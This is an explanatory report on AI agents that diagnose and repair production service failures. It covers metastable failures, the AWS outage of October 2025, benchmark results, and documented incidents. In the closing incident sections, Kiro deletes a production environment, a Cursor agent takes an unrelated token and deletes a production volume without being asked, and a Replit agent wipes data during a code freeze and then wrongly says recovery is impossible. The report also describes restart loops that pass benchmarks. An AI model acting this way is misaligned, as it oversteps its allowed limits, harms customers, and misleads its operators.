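The command `kubectl scale deployment/payments --replicas=20` doubles the number of replicas in a service that has ten. If the replicas were at 70% load before traffic doubled, this brings them back to 70%. Kubernetes can start the new replicas only if the cluster has free machines or can obtain them. Otherwise they stay in the Pending state and add no capacity.

Adding replicas helps only if the replicas are the bottleneck. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes a database that can answer 300 requests a second. With a cache that answers 90% of requests, the system can support 3,000 a second. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times the requests it can handle, and extra copies of the payment service would only send it more queries. With a cache that answers 99% of requests, the load on the database would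 rise a hundredfold, which automatic scaling is unlikely to cover in time. Palcuie's example of the lost cache, which Claude repeatedly mistook for a rise in demand, is a failure of this type.

If the new capacity is working, both the load per replica and the error rate fall. If the load falls but the errors continue, the bottleneck is somewhere else.

### When an overload outlasts its cause

Sometimes a brief fault overloads a service, and the overload continues even after someone removes the fault. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) named this a *metastable failure*. A remediation agent can't fix it with the obvious repair, which is to undo whatever started the overload.

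SREGym includes such a failure in a hotel-booking application. The application's services time out a call after 50 milliseconds and retry it up to 30 times, and customers send 3,000 requests a second. The benchmark then briefly overloads the processor, which slows responses past 50 milliseconds and triggers retries. Each call can become as many as 31, so 3,000 calls a second could at worst become 93,000. When the processor recovers, the servers are still busy with calls that have already timed out. New calls wait behind these, time out in turn, and produce more retries. Clark and colleagues found that none of the agents they tested identified both of the interacting causes.

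*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) simulates a server that can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. Clients wait five seconds for an answer and retry up to five times. Traffic rises to 15 requests a second for ten minutes, then returns to 5. The server recovers if its queue can hold only 35 requests, but if the queue can hold 150, it doesn't recover in the remaining half hour of the simulation.

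The difference comes from how long requests wait. A full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to clear, so clients have given up on every request in it before the server reaches it. They retry each failed request up to five times, which can turn 5 requests a second into 30, three times what the server can handle. A full queue of 35 clears in 3.5 seconds, so although the server turns some requests away, it answers those it accepts before the client gives up.

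According to Huang and colleagues, a service is safe whatever the trigger if its normal load is below its capacity divided by the largest factor by which feedback can multiply the work. If the feedback also reduces capacity, as when a program spends more and more time on garbage collection, the divisor must also include the factor by which capacity falls. With at most two retries, one request can become three, so the service is safe below a third of its capacity. With 30 retries, the limit is about 3%. Most companies would consider that too wasteful of machines, so they run above the limit and accept some risk. A service above the limit won't necessarily collapse, as the server with the short queue shows.

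"Metastable Failures in the Wild" describes 22 failures, some of them only probable, at 11 organisations, in which a service stayed overloaded after the original trigger was gone. Retries sustained more than half of them. In one experiment, a database's main server temporarily lost 80% of its processor capacity. The database recovered by itself when the loss lasted nine seconds, but when it lasted ten, successful requests stayed about 90% below normal. An agent that spends two minutes gathering evidence would act long after that point. Protection against failures this fast has to be part of the service, for example a limit on retries.

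When client retries keep a service overloaded, restarting its servers can prolong the failure. Each restart removes more capacity while the clients keep retrying, and the new process starts with an empty cache and immediately receives the whole backlog. Slides from a 2023 USENIX conference describe an outage of this kind across several regions. Engineers switched machines off and on again, some machines ran out of memory and crashed, and waiting traffic overwhelmed each region that recovered. The engineers then tightened the limits on incoming requests.

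A restart sometimes ends a failure that reducing traffic does not. Huang and colleagues describe a load test at Twitter that left a service with a long queue. The queue filled the memory, so the program spent more time clearing memory, which made the queue longer. Operators reduced traffic to its level before the test, but the success rate kept falling. It recovered only after they restarted the service, presumably because the restart emptied the queue.

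Whether a restart helps depends on what keeps the overload going. If the cause is a queue inside the server, a restart clears it. If the cause is client traffic, someone first has to reduce the traffic or add enough capacity to serve it. In more than half of the published cases, engineers rejected or slowed some requests, which is called *load shedding*. This is a hard choice for an agent because it deliberately fails some customers' requests, and it is hard to know how many to turn away without understanding the feedback that sustains the overload. An agent can at least recognise the situation. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes a server whose queues stay full while it does almost no useful work, long after the original stress has gone.

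*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines more lasting remedies. In its model of a retry storm, the failure disappears if clients wait longer after each failed attempt. Having the server answer original requests before retries can be even better, because it avoids the extra waiting.

They also describe a failure that the automatic repair kept going. A large gaming platform had a manager program that maintained a minimum number of active servers. Some servers crashed, and the rest became so busy that they failed to send their regular signals to the manager on time. The manager treated them as dead, put them to sleep and woke idle ones. Sleep took effect at once, but waking took time, so the load fell on even fewer servers, which then missed their own signals. This continued after the crashed servers had recovered. In their redesign, the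 manager delays each sleep command until the replacements are awake. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, this design settles at the right number of servers. The same rule would suit an agent that replaces unhealthy replicas, so that it starts the new ones before stopping the old ones.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

On 19 and 20 October 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS) had a long outage in its Northern Virginia region, us-east-1. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces it to automation that could change production by itself. This was conventional automation, not an AI agent.

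The failure began in DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services use. A program called the DNS Planner regularly writes plans for which load balancers should receive DynamoDB's traffic. Three independent copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, put those plans into the DNS records. Just before midnight Pacific time, two of the Enactors got in each other's way:

1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, and then ran into unusual delays while applying it.
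2. The second Enactor applied a much newer plan everywhere and started to delete old plans.
3. The first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address and replaced the newer plan there with its old one. Its check was by then out of date.
4. The second Enactor deleted the old plan, which was now the plan in force. This removed every network address for DynamoDB in the region.

From 11:48 PM, nobody could open a new connection to DynamoDB through that address. The deletion also left the records in a state that no Enactor could update, so engineers had to repair them by hand. They identified the problem at 12:38 AM and had restored the records by 2:25 AM. Customers reconnected over the next 15 minutes as their stored DNS answers expired. An agent that investigates, proposes an action and waits for approval can make the same mistake as the first Enactor, because the system may change in the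 meantime. It needs to repeat its checks just before it acts.

EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines, did not recover when AWS repaired DynamoDB. The program that manages EC2's physical servers holds a temporary *lease* on each one that it must renew every few minutes. Many leases had expired during the DynamoDB failure, and a server without a lease can't start new virtual machines. At 2:25 the program tried to renew them all, but there were so many that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS calls this congestive collapse. It fits the definition of a metastable failure because it continued after the original cause was gone.

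AWS had no established procedure for this situation. After trying several other fixes, engineers slowed the incoming work at 4:14 and began restarting selected management hosts. The restarts emptied the queues, and by 5:28 every server had a lease again. Because engineers had slowed the work first, the restarted hosts did not face the full load at once.

Another repair mechanism then began to cause harm. AWS's network load balancers have a separate system that tests their machines and the customers' servers behind them, and removes any that fail. Because of the backlog in EC2, new virtual machines were entering service before their network settings had arrived, so they failed the test. The system removed them, then put them back when the next test succeeded. Some of the load balancers and servers it removed were healthy.

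This switching back and forth overloaded the testing system and slowed its tests. The slow tests triggered an automatic move of traffic away from entire *availability zones*, the separate groups of data centres within a region. That took more capacity out of service, and customers whose remaining capacity was too small saw connection errors. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52. At 9:36 engineers turned off the automatic move, which brought all the healthy capacity back into service and ended the connection errors. They turned the automatic move back on at 2:09 PM, after EC2 had recovered.

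Some machines in Redshift, AWS's data warehouse, could not renew their credentials, so its automation began replacing them. EC2 could not supply new machines, so the replacements stalled, and the affected databases could not answer queries in the meantime. AWS finished restoring them at 4:05 AM on 21 October, almost 26 hours after DynamoDB had recovered. Before replacing a machine, an agent should confirm that it can get a new one.

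AWS turned off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it had fixed the conflict between them. It also announced a limit on how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger a move between zones. Such a limit applies even when the health checks are wrong. A remediation agent could have a similar limit. For the service with ten replicas at 70% load, the limit would be two replicas at a time, however many the agent classified as unhealthy.

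## How well do agents diagnose and fix failures in tests?

To test agents without breaking a real service, researchers use a *live benchmark*. They run an application on test machines, send it artificial customer traffic, break something on purpose and give an agent tools for reading and changing the system. When the agent reports that it has finished, a program checks whether the application works again. Some benchmarks are easier to run because they give the agent only recorded telemetry. They can test diagnosis but not repair, because recorded data doesn't change when an agent restarts a service.

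### How SREGym works

The hotel-booking application with the retry storm belongs to SREGym, a live benchmark with 90 problems. Its applications, which also include a social network and a train-ticket shop, all run on Kubernetes. The faults range from a wrong port number in a configuration file to bad sectors on a disk. An agent has up to 30 minutes and can query metrics, logs and traces and run `kubectl` commands.

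SREGym scores the agent's two submissions separately. The first is a written diagnosis, which a language model compares with the true cause by answering nine yes-or-no questions: three about where the fault is, three about what kind of fault it is, and three about how far its effects reach. A diagnosis needs seven favourable answers to pass, so it will fail if it gets the location and effects right but misses the kind of fault entirely. Clark and colleagues also had a human expert mark 100 diagnoses, and the expert agreed with the model on 95.

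The agent then tries to end the failure and submits again. This time, ordinary code checks whether the fault is gone and whether the system is healthy, for example by measuring the share of customer requests that succeed.

A real system also has many small faults unrelated to the outage. SREGym can imitate these with *noise*. Every five minutes it starts two random disturbances, such as a crash in an unrelated program or a slow network connection, and ends them two minutes later. An agent that reads the logs during a disturbance will see errors that have nothing to do with the outage.

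### The results from May 2026

Clark and colleagues tested two general coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and Stratus, a research agent built for repairing services. Each attempted every problem three times without noise and three times with it, which makes 270 runs per row:

| Agent and model | Noise | Correct diagnosis | Successful mitigation | Both in the same run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
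| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | no | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | yes | 62.6% | 76.3% | 53.7% |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | no | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | yes | 51.5% | 61.1% | 39.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | no | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | yes | 59.3% | 61.9% | 45.9% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | no | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | yes | 38.1% | 41.9% | 26.7% |

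Noise made every agent worse at diagnosis, but it hardly changed how often the two coding agents ended the failure (mitigation). Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 also lost 17 points on mitigation and often ran out of time. Without noise, it had the best mitigation rate of any agent, which Clark and colleagues attribute to its ability to undo a failed repair and try again.

The choice of model mattered more than the choice of agent. Stratus succeeded from start to finish twice as often with Sonnet 4.6 as with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The three agents with stronger models were within eight points of each other in the runs without noise.

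Codex took a little over six minutes on average to finish its repair and Claude Code took almost twelve, counting each run that timed out as 30 minutes. A service with a 99.9% uptime target can be down for about 43 minutes a month, so six minutes is a good response time and twelve is tolerable. But Codex ended fewer failures, which partly explains why it was faster.

### Unfamiliar faults

Success rates varied widely by kind of problem. Clark and colleagues took 34 of the 90 problems from two older benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, and wrote 43 more along similar lines. The other 13 involve failures that those benchmarks lack, such as hardware faults and metastable failures. Without noise, Claude Code's end-to-end success rate fell from 60.8% on the older problems to 28.2% on these 13. Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 fell from 63.7% to 17.9%, and Codex from 57.8% to 15.4%.

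These rates are rough because they come from only 39 runs, three on each of 13 problems. Claude Code succeeded in 11 of the 39 without noise and in 19 with it. There is no obvious reason noise would help, and the difference may well be chance. Chance less easily explains a fall as large as the one from 60.8% to 28.2%, which all three agents with strong models show.

In one of the 13 problems, a disk returns occasional read errors. The databases on that machine crash, and their logs record an "input/output error". An engineer who has lost a disk would check the operating system's log or the disk's health report. In nine runs without noise, none of the three agents suggested either. They blamed dropped connections, too many users, or an application that didn't handle the error gracefully. No diagnosis got more than two of the nine questions right, and none identified the kind of fault. Acting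 on any of these explanations would leave the database on the failing disk, where it would keep crashing.

In another problem, a bad setting makes every program spend too much time clearing unused memory. One agent never looked at that setting. It saw a delay of about 300 milliseconds between two services and concluded that somebody had added a network rule delaying traffic by 150 milliseconds in each direction. No such rule existed, so its proposed repairs could not have worked. This would be an odd first suspicion in a real company, but adding network delay is a standard way for testers to inject a fault, so the agent may have been guessing at what a tester would do.

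### Stopping at the first anomaly

Clark and colleagues found that all the agents tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the cause. In one test, the front end of an online shop lacked a setting it needed, but neither Stratus nor Claude Code inspected the front end in any run. Stratus blamed a different program that had a low memory limit, and Claude Code blamed the software that collects traces. Both had found something that looked slightly wrong, but almost any running system contains something like that.

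Besides skipping checks, the agents disregarded evidence they already had. In one problem, a database has the wrong password, so the program that uses it crashes. The agents could see that the program reached the database over the network but failed to connect as a user, which points to a login problem. One agent mentioned the password command several times but still blamed a shortage of memory. Once an agent has written down a cause, it tends to interpret later evidence as support for it, and it may spend the repair phase raising a memory limit instead of fixing the password.

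This resembles the lost-cache mistake that Palcuie keeps correcting at Anthropic, but here nobody is present to correct it. Cognition, which makes the on-call agent Devin, reports that newer models make the same mistake on real systems. Rachleff and colleagues write that engineers still have to tell agents to investigate further. Their remedy is a second agent that reads the first one's recent reasoning and results as it works, and objects if it has ignored contradictory data or treated a recent release as proof of the cause.

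### Repairs that work for the wrong reason

SREGym scores diagnosis and repair separately. Agents ended the failure in 68% to 89% of runs when their diagnosis was correct and in 22% to 62% when it was wrong, depending on the agent, the model and the noise.

An agent with a wrong diagnosis can still fix a failure in two ways. It may recognise a symptom and apply a repair that often works, such as a restart, without knowing why it works. Or it may notice that the failure continues, drop its first explanation and try something else. In runs without noise, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 made an average of 3.8 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one. SREGym gives agents no feedback on their diagnoses, so Stratus had to infer from the state of the system whether its diagnosis was right.

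A successful repair doesn't guarantee that the explanation in an agent's report is right. The table shows that, with noise, Claude Code ended 76.3% of the failures, and in 53.7% of all runs it also diagnosed them correctly. Its diagnosis was therefore correct in 70% of the runs where the repair worked, only seven points more than the 63% across all runs. Depending on the agent, between a sixth and just over a third of successful repairs followed a wrong diagnosis. Some of those agents may have found the true cause during the repair, but the diagnosis score covers only their first submission.

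A service's recovery is good evidence that customers are better off, but it only weakly supports the agent's diagnosis of the cause. If the agent records a wrong diagnosis alongside a repair that worked, the diagnosis will seem better tested than it is.

### From a diagnosis to an action

Agents also fail by naming the cause correctly but choosing the wrong repair. Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026) studied how models choose repairs in *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, using 302 recorded incidents from a demonstration online shop. They gave a model the system's logs, metrics and state, and asked it to name the faulty service and the type of fault, then choose an action and a target for it. They had listed the valid plans for each incident beforehand.

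The strongest models could also look up similar incidents. They named the right service in 91.4% to 99.7% of cases but gave a valid plan in only 36.8% to 60.3%. Even when they identified both the service and the type of fault correctly, 39.5% to 62% of their plans were invalid. In one incident, the shopping-cart service cannot look up network addresses. The valid action is to repair the lookup. Restarting the service doesn't help because the new copy has the same problem.

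As a control, Qi and colleagues tested a fixed table that assigns one action to each fault type, such as more memory for memory pressure. Given the correct service and fault type, the table produced a valid plan 59.9% of the time, almost exactly as often as the best language model. Choosing a repair therefore requires more than the fault type. It also requires details such as which traffic rule changed or which limit a program has reached, and the models often failed to turn the evidence for those details into a plan.

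The researchers also tried plans on a running copy of the shop. With one model, Qwen, 146 of the 302 plans were valid on paper, and all 146 worked in practice, so validity was a good sign that a plan would work. The count leaves out the rejected plans, so it doesn't show whether any of those would have worked too.

These rates are lower than SREGym's 68% to 89% after a correct diagnosis, probably because the tasks differ. Qi and colleagues scored a single plan, while an agent in SREGym can try a repair, watch the result and try again, as Stratus usually did. Part of the difference therefore comes from repairs that succeeded only after failed attempts, which in production would happen on a live system.

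### Perfect scores on SREGym-Lite

All of these SREGym results come from models of spring 2026. Newer models do much better on SREGym-Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark with 17 faults. In October, Cognition tested its own agent, Devin Oncall, on Lite, and Rachleff and colleagues report that it diagnosed and fixed every fault with either GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. A rival agent, CloudThinker, also reached 100% with GPT-6 Astra on SREGym's public leaderboard.

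On a chart that runs from July to October, the best published scores rise from 45.1% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 76.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 85.3% for Claude Fable 5.1 and then 100%. Sonnet 5 ran in Claude Code, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and the last two in Devin, so part of the rise may come from better harnesses.

Cognition calls Lite the "more curated" version but doesn't explain how it chose the 17 faults. They don't look like an easy selection, since Claude Code scored 45.1% on Lite with Sonnet 5, less than the 60.7% it had scored on the full set with the older Sonnet 4.6. Cognition also doesn't say how many times it ran each fault. Its 85.3% is consistent with two runs per fault (29 successes in 34 runs), but not with one or three. Even with repeated runs, an agent could score perfectly on 17 faults and still fail often enough to matter in production.

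The full set of 90 problems has no comparable update. Datadog, a monitoring company, tested Scout 1.0, its own model for investigating incidents, on SREGym in October. *Datadog launches Scout 1.0 for production issue checks* (Sugue, 2026) reports that Datadog called it competitive with leading models at half their cost or less, but that comparison does not show its success rate. Clark and colleagues have since revised their paper to mention both Scout and Devin Oncall, but its results for the full set still come from the spring models. It is unclear whether the agents with perfect scores on Lite would now recognise the failing disk.

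SREGym's largest application has 40 services, while companies such as Uber and Netflix run thousands, so an agent there would find far more anomalies that could plausibly explain a failure. Clark and colleagues say a high score is necessary but not sufficient to show that an agent can safely be given access to production.

### Passing a test without repairing anything

A score also depends on what the checking program accepts as a repair. ITBench, a benchmark developed by IBM, counts a failure as mitigated when its alert clears. Repeated restarts can pass 8 of 18 repair problems (44%) on this benchmark. *ITBench* (Jha et al., 2025), the paper that introduced it, reported that agents using the best models of the time resolved 11.4% of its reliability scenarios. The two percentages cover different sets of problems, but a test of reasoning is less convincing if a script can do so well on any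 part of it without diagnosing the failures.

AIOpsLab has a different weakness. It counts a repair as successful if every service is running afterwards, according to *Incident-Arena* (2026), which compares benchmarks of this kind. A payment service that rejects every card would pass that check, just as it would pass a simple liveness probe.

In both benchmarks, the program that causes the fault runs in the same cluster, so the agent can also find it and switch it off. Some faults have no other remedy. For example, if a testing tool drops a tenth of all network packets, the network has no defect to fix, and the failure ends when the tool stops. SREGym hides its tools from the agent and tries to inject real defects, such as a wrong setting, that the agent can find and correct.

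Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA* (2026), a successor to ITBench made with IBM, avoids the restart loop by testing diagnosis alone. According to an article on Hugging Face, the best score at its launch in May was 47%, by Claude Opus 4.7. The scoring penalises agents for naming extra causes. It also counts the fault-injecting program as a wrong answer, even though that program literally caused the failure. Longer investigations didn't necessarily help. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took 83 turns on average and scored 30%, while the much smaller Gemma 4 took 58 and scored 37%.

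How a paper counts attempts can matter as much as how it checks whether a repair worked. *AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with one part that plans, one that can only read, and one that makes changes from an approved list of commands. The agent solved 66.3% of AIOpsLab's 86 tasks, against 41.9% for the previous best system. The 66.3% counts a task as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeds. An agent with a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt would solve 67% of tasks by that measure, since 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so 20% isn't AOI's actual rate, but the example shows how far a best-of-five score can be from the chance that a repair works on the first try.

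Yang and colleagues also trained a small model that a company can run on its own machines. In single attempts at 63 tasks it hadn't trained on, it scored 42.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 41.3%, a difference of one task. The same small model scored 33.7% before training, which is a more meaningful comparison. AIOpsLab splits each failure into separate tasks for detecting, locating, explaining and mitigating it, so a score across its tasks isn't the share of failures repaired.

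### Whether tests count the damage

SREGym's success rates treat all failed runs alike, so an agent that changes nothing gets the same score as one that takes down three healthy services. A company deciding whether to grant an agent write access may care more about that difference than about a few points of success. *Incident-Arena* cites an experiment by Ji and colleagues in which coding agents given vague instructions for operations work overstepped the limits on their actions in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs.

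Several benchmarks from the second half of 2026 measure the harm agents cause. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) calculates an agent's *intervention risk* by adding its actions outside the scope of the incident to its attempts at forbidden actions, then dividing by all the actions it carried out plus those attempts. If an agent carries out 18 actions, two of them on unrelated services, and attempts two forbidden ones, its risk is 4/20, or 20%. This measure counts a needless restart the same as an attempt to delete everything, and an agent can lower its risk by adding harmless actions. *SRE-Marathon* therefore also adds up the customer traffic that met errors or waited more than 2.5 seconds. That total would reveal an agent that makes an outage worse before ending it.

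*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) measures *collateral damage*, the share of previously healthy services that are worse off after a repair. In 500 trials, a language model acting directly restored the system within five minutes 64% of the time and degraded 25.6% of healthy services. Fixed rules did slightly better, restoring the system 66% of the time and degrading 19.8% of healthy services. The paper's own system, GuardedAct, which tests each action in a sandbox before applying it, restored the system in 87.4% of trials and degraded 5.2% of healthy services. The trials cover only five kinds of failure and were designed by GuardedAct's developers, so the comparison between the language model and fixed rules is more interesting than the exact size of GuardedAct's lead. The damage figures also combine successful and failed repairs, so they don't show how much harm a failed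 repair does on average.

Partial credit can reveal incomplete repairs. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks whether a repair lasts, whether the agent cleaned up after itself, and whether conditions that should always hold are still met. Each of the 12 incidents has between 4 and 26 checks. Claude Fable 5 got full marks on eight incidents but only about half marks on two. A test that checked only whether the service was running might have passed one or both of those two repairs.

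The closest thing to a separate score for damage comes from outside this field. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) tests agents on customer-service and IT-support tasks and compares the whole database before and after each run. It counts any irreversible change the agent makes outside its task as damage, whether or not the task succeeds, and even if the run later crashes. The paper argues that a single run per task misses much of the damage, because an agent may do harm on one attempt and none on the next. This definition would be too narrow for production services, where a needless restart can make thousands of customers' requests fail without irreversibly changing any data.

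An agent can also do damage by acting when nothing is wrong. ITBench has no cases without a fault, so it can't be used to test whether an agent would leave a healthy service alone. Some newer tests include such cases. *Incident-Arena* lists one with 884 incidents and 195 fault-free controls, which is probably Traversal's *ORCA-Bench*, since the total matches that benchmark's 1,079 cases. Traversal, which built *ORCA-Bench* with researchers at Cornell Tech and Columbia University, reports that the best models identified the root cause only 25% of the time and that models named an implausible one in up to 40% of incidents.

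### Evidence from real incidents

Companies that use agents in production have published many favourable reports, but few of them are measurements. In Cognition's announcement, Reducto's technical chief says that engineers there, for the most part, no longer get paged. That benefits the engineers, but it doesn't show that the service is more reliable, because pages would also drop if the agent were closing alerts that somebody ought to have seen. The announcement also describes an incident at Reducto in which Devin noticed a worrying trend well before the company's own alerts fired, but Cognition, as the vendor, chose which incidents to describe.

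Rachleff and colleagues write that at AngelList, Devin correctly identifies root causes 3.5 times as often as Sky, the company's previous tool. If both tools worked on the same incidents, Sky can't have been right more than 29% of the time, because 3.5 times anything higher would exceed 100%. Without Sky's actual rate, the ratio doesn't show how often Devin is right. If Sky was right 10% of the time, for example, Devin is right 35% of the time. The claim that Devin handled half of AngelList's incidents by itself is also hard to assess, because the announcement's summary of the case omits how many incidents there were, how serious they were and who confirmed the repairs.

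Datadog's internal test, AlertEval, falls between a benchmark and a field trial. It replays stored telemetry from real alerts and compares a model's answer with the explanation engineers wrote at the time. Sugue reports that Scout matched GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on Datadog's target scenarios for between a third and an eighth of the cost. AlertEval uses real failures instead of invented ones, but it covers only investigation, and Datadog ran it on its own product. EconoTimes' *Datadog Expands Bits AI, Adds AI Control Plane as Shares Rise 3.22%* (2026) reports that Datadog had built Scout into its incident-response product by the end of November.

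Google's A/B test of incident hypotheses and Microsoft's field study of GraphMind are better measurements and found more modest benefits. Both studied observers, whose findings a person then used. A comparable measure for a remediation agent would be the share of its restarts and rollbacks after which customers saw fewer errors and the alert did not return. Google's count of the incidents AI Operator has worked on doesn't measure this.

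## What has gone wrong when agents could change production?

Companies rarely publish how often their agents' repairs fail, so most of the public evidence of harm comes from individual incidents. Four are documented in enough detail to examine. Three involved coding agents, which write and run software for a developer, and the fourth, at Microsoft, involved a remediation agent.

The coding incidents are still relevant to remediation agents, because a command that deletes a database has the same effect whichever kind of agent sends it. But a remediation agent can't work without access to production, whereas the coding agents at PocketOS and Replit didn't need to reach live data to do their work and could have been cut off from it with little disruption.

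### AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon's cloud customers what they are spending, was down in part of mainland China for about 13 hours. That is 18 months' error budget for a service with a 99.9% availability target. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes, and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment" the service ran on (Rosner-Uddin, *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services*, 2026).

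Nobody has published the original task. A senior AWS employee told Rosner-Uddin only that engineers had let the agent "resolve an issue without intervention". If so, they were using a coding agent for a remediation agent's job. Deleting and recreating an environment is often a sensible repair in testing because, like a restart, it returns everything to a known state, but in production it may leave customers without service until the rebuild is finished.

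AWS employees said the company gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them. The engineers involved could make this change without the second person's approval that would normally be required. Amazon told the newspaper that Kiro "requests authorisation before taking any action" by default, and that this engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Neither the employees nor Amazon has explained whether Kiro asked before deleting the environment, or how AWS restored the service.

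In a reply the next day, Amazon blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program can use), and said AI was not the cause. It added that the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customers had inquired about it. It did not deny that Kiro had deleted the environment.

The extent of the outage is also disputed. In a statement in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, AWS says the outage affected one of its two regions in mainland China. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, writes that Cost Explorer went down for the whole Chinese partition, a separately run part of AWS. Both accounts could be true if one region provides Cost Explorer for both regions.

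Three employees also told Rosner-Uddin that Amazon Q Developer, an older AI assistant, had been involved in an earlier outage. Amazon first said that user error had caused both incidents and that the earlier one had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". In its published reply, it then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". The two statements are compatible if the outage was in an internal system, but no account specifies the system, the length of the outage or what the tool did.

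After the December incident, AWS made peer review mandatory for production access. A separate dispute about review rules followed in March 2026, when Amazon's retail site had four serious incidents in a week (Fortune, 2026). One locked shoppers out of checkout for six hours. Junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*.

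Amazon placed about 335 critical retail systems under a temporary "code safety reset" that slowed changes to them, according to internal documents described in The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*. The company denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

Amazon also said that only one of the retail incidents involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, but the tool itself made no changes.

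### PocketOS, April 2026

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, gives the most detailed account. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in *staging*, a test version of the system, when it found that a credential didn't match. It tried to solve the problem by deleting a *volume*, the storage that holds a service's data, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

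To do this, the agent needed access to Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. It searched for a token, a string of characters that works like a password, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains and didn't know that it could also delete volumes. The agent sent one request to delete the volume, which held production data. Railway's system carried out the deletion in nine seconds without requiring confirmation.

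Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume also deletes its backups. Crane restored the most recent copy he could find, which was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental companies had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest.

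Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the company recovered the deleted database and the customer has all its data back. Railway keeps disaster backups at another site, even for customers who haven't set up backups. Crane confirmed the recovery. He and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both say in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) that it took 30 minutes from the time Cooper got involved.

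Leib dates Crane's announcement to Sunday 26 April, while Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* shows it dated 27 April. The rental companies therefore worked without recent records for about two days, although restoring them took half an hour. Most of the delay seems to have been spent finding out that recovery was possible and reaching someone who could do it.

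Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Railway's Abdelwahab replies that customers could already restrict a token to a single workspace or project, but concedes that the process of creating one didn't make this option obvious. He also acknowledges that Railway's dashboard delayed deletions by 48 hours, while the older programming interface that the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the delay to that interface.

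Crane also blames Cursor, which advertised guardrails against destructive actions. When he asked the agent to explain itself, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. He calls this a confession. The explanation fits the events, but a model can write a plausible account of its reasons on request, so the log of its commands is better evidence. One of the safety rules the agent said it had broken forbade destructive commands in Git, a tool for tracking versions of code, and read literally, that rule didn't cover a request to a hosting company.

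### Replit, July 2025

Replit sells an agent that builds software from plain-language descriptions. Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, spent nine days using it to build an app. The agent then deleted a database with records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, according to SaaStr's account. Lemkin had declared a *code freeze*, a period in which nobody may change anything, but he could not enforce it because on Replit the freeze was only an instruction to the agent.

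The agent could reach the live data because the app used a single database for development and production. SaaStr writes that it had never expected this. The agent's queries returned no results, and it then ran commands that destroyed the data. SaaStr repeats the agent's own description that it "panicked", but that doesn't explain how the agent interpreted the empty results.

When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent told him that it had destroyed every version of the database, so a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway, and it worked. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) quotes his 19 July post about the rollback, written the day after he reported the deletion. The Stack pointed out that Replit had promised in its documentation that a rollback would cover "any database changes". If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might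 have given up on data that he could restore.

SaaStr calls the agent's answer a lie. TechTarget reports a simpler explanation from Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, who said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". A model can produce a confident answer without the right document, so the answer could be false without any intent to deceive. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that, knowing this, he would have challenged the agent's claim.

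Replit did not contest the main facts. Masad called the deletion "unacceptable", promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem, as NDTV reported, and began separating development databases from production ones. SaaStr welcomes the separation but disputes that it is enough, saying Replit still cannot enforce a code freeze.

### Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent

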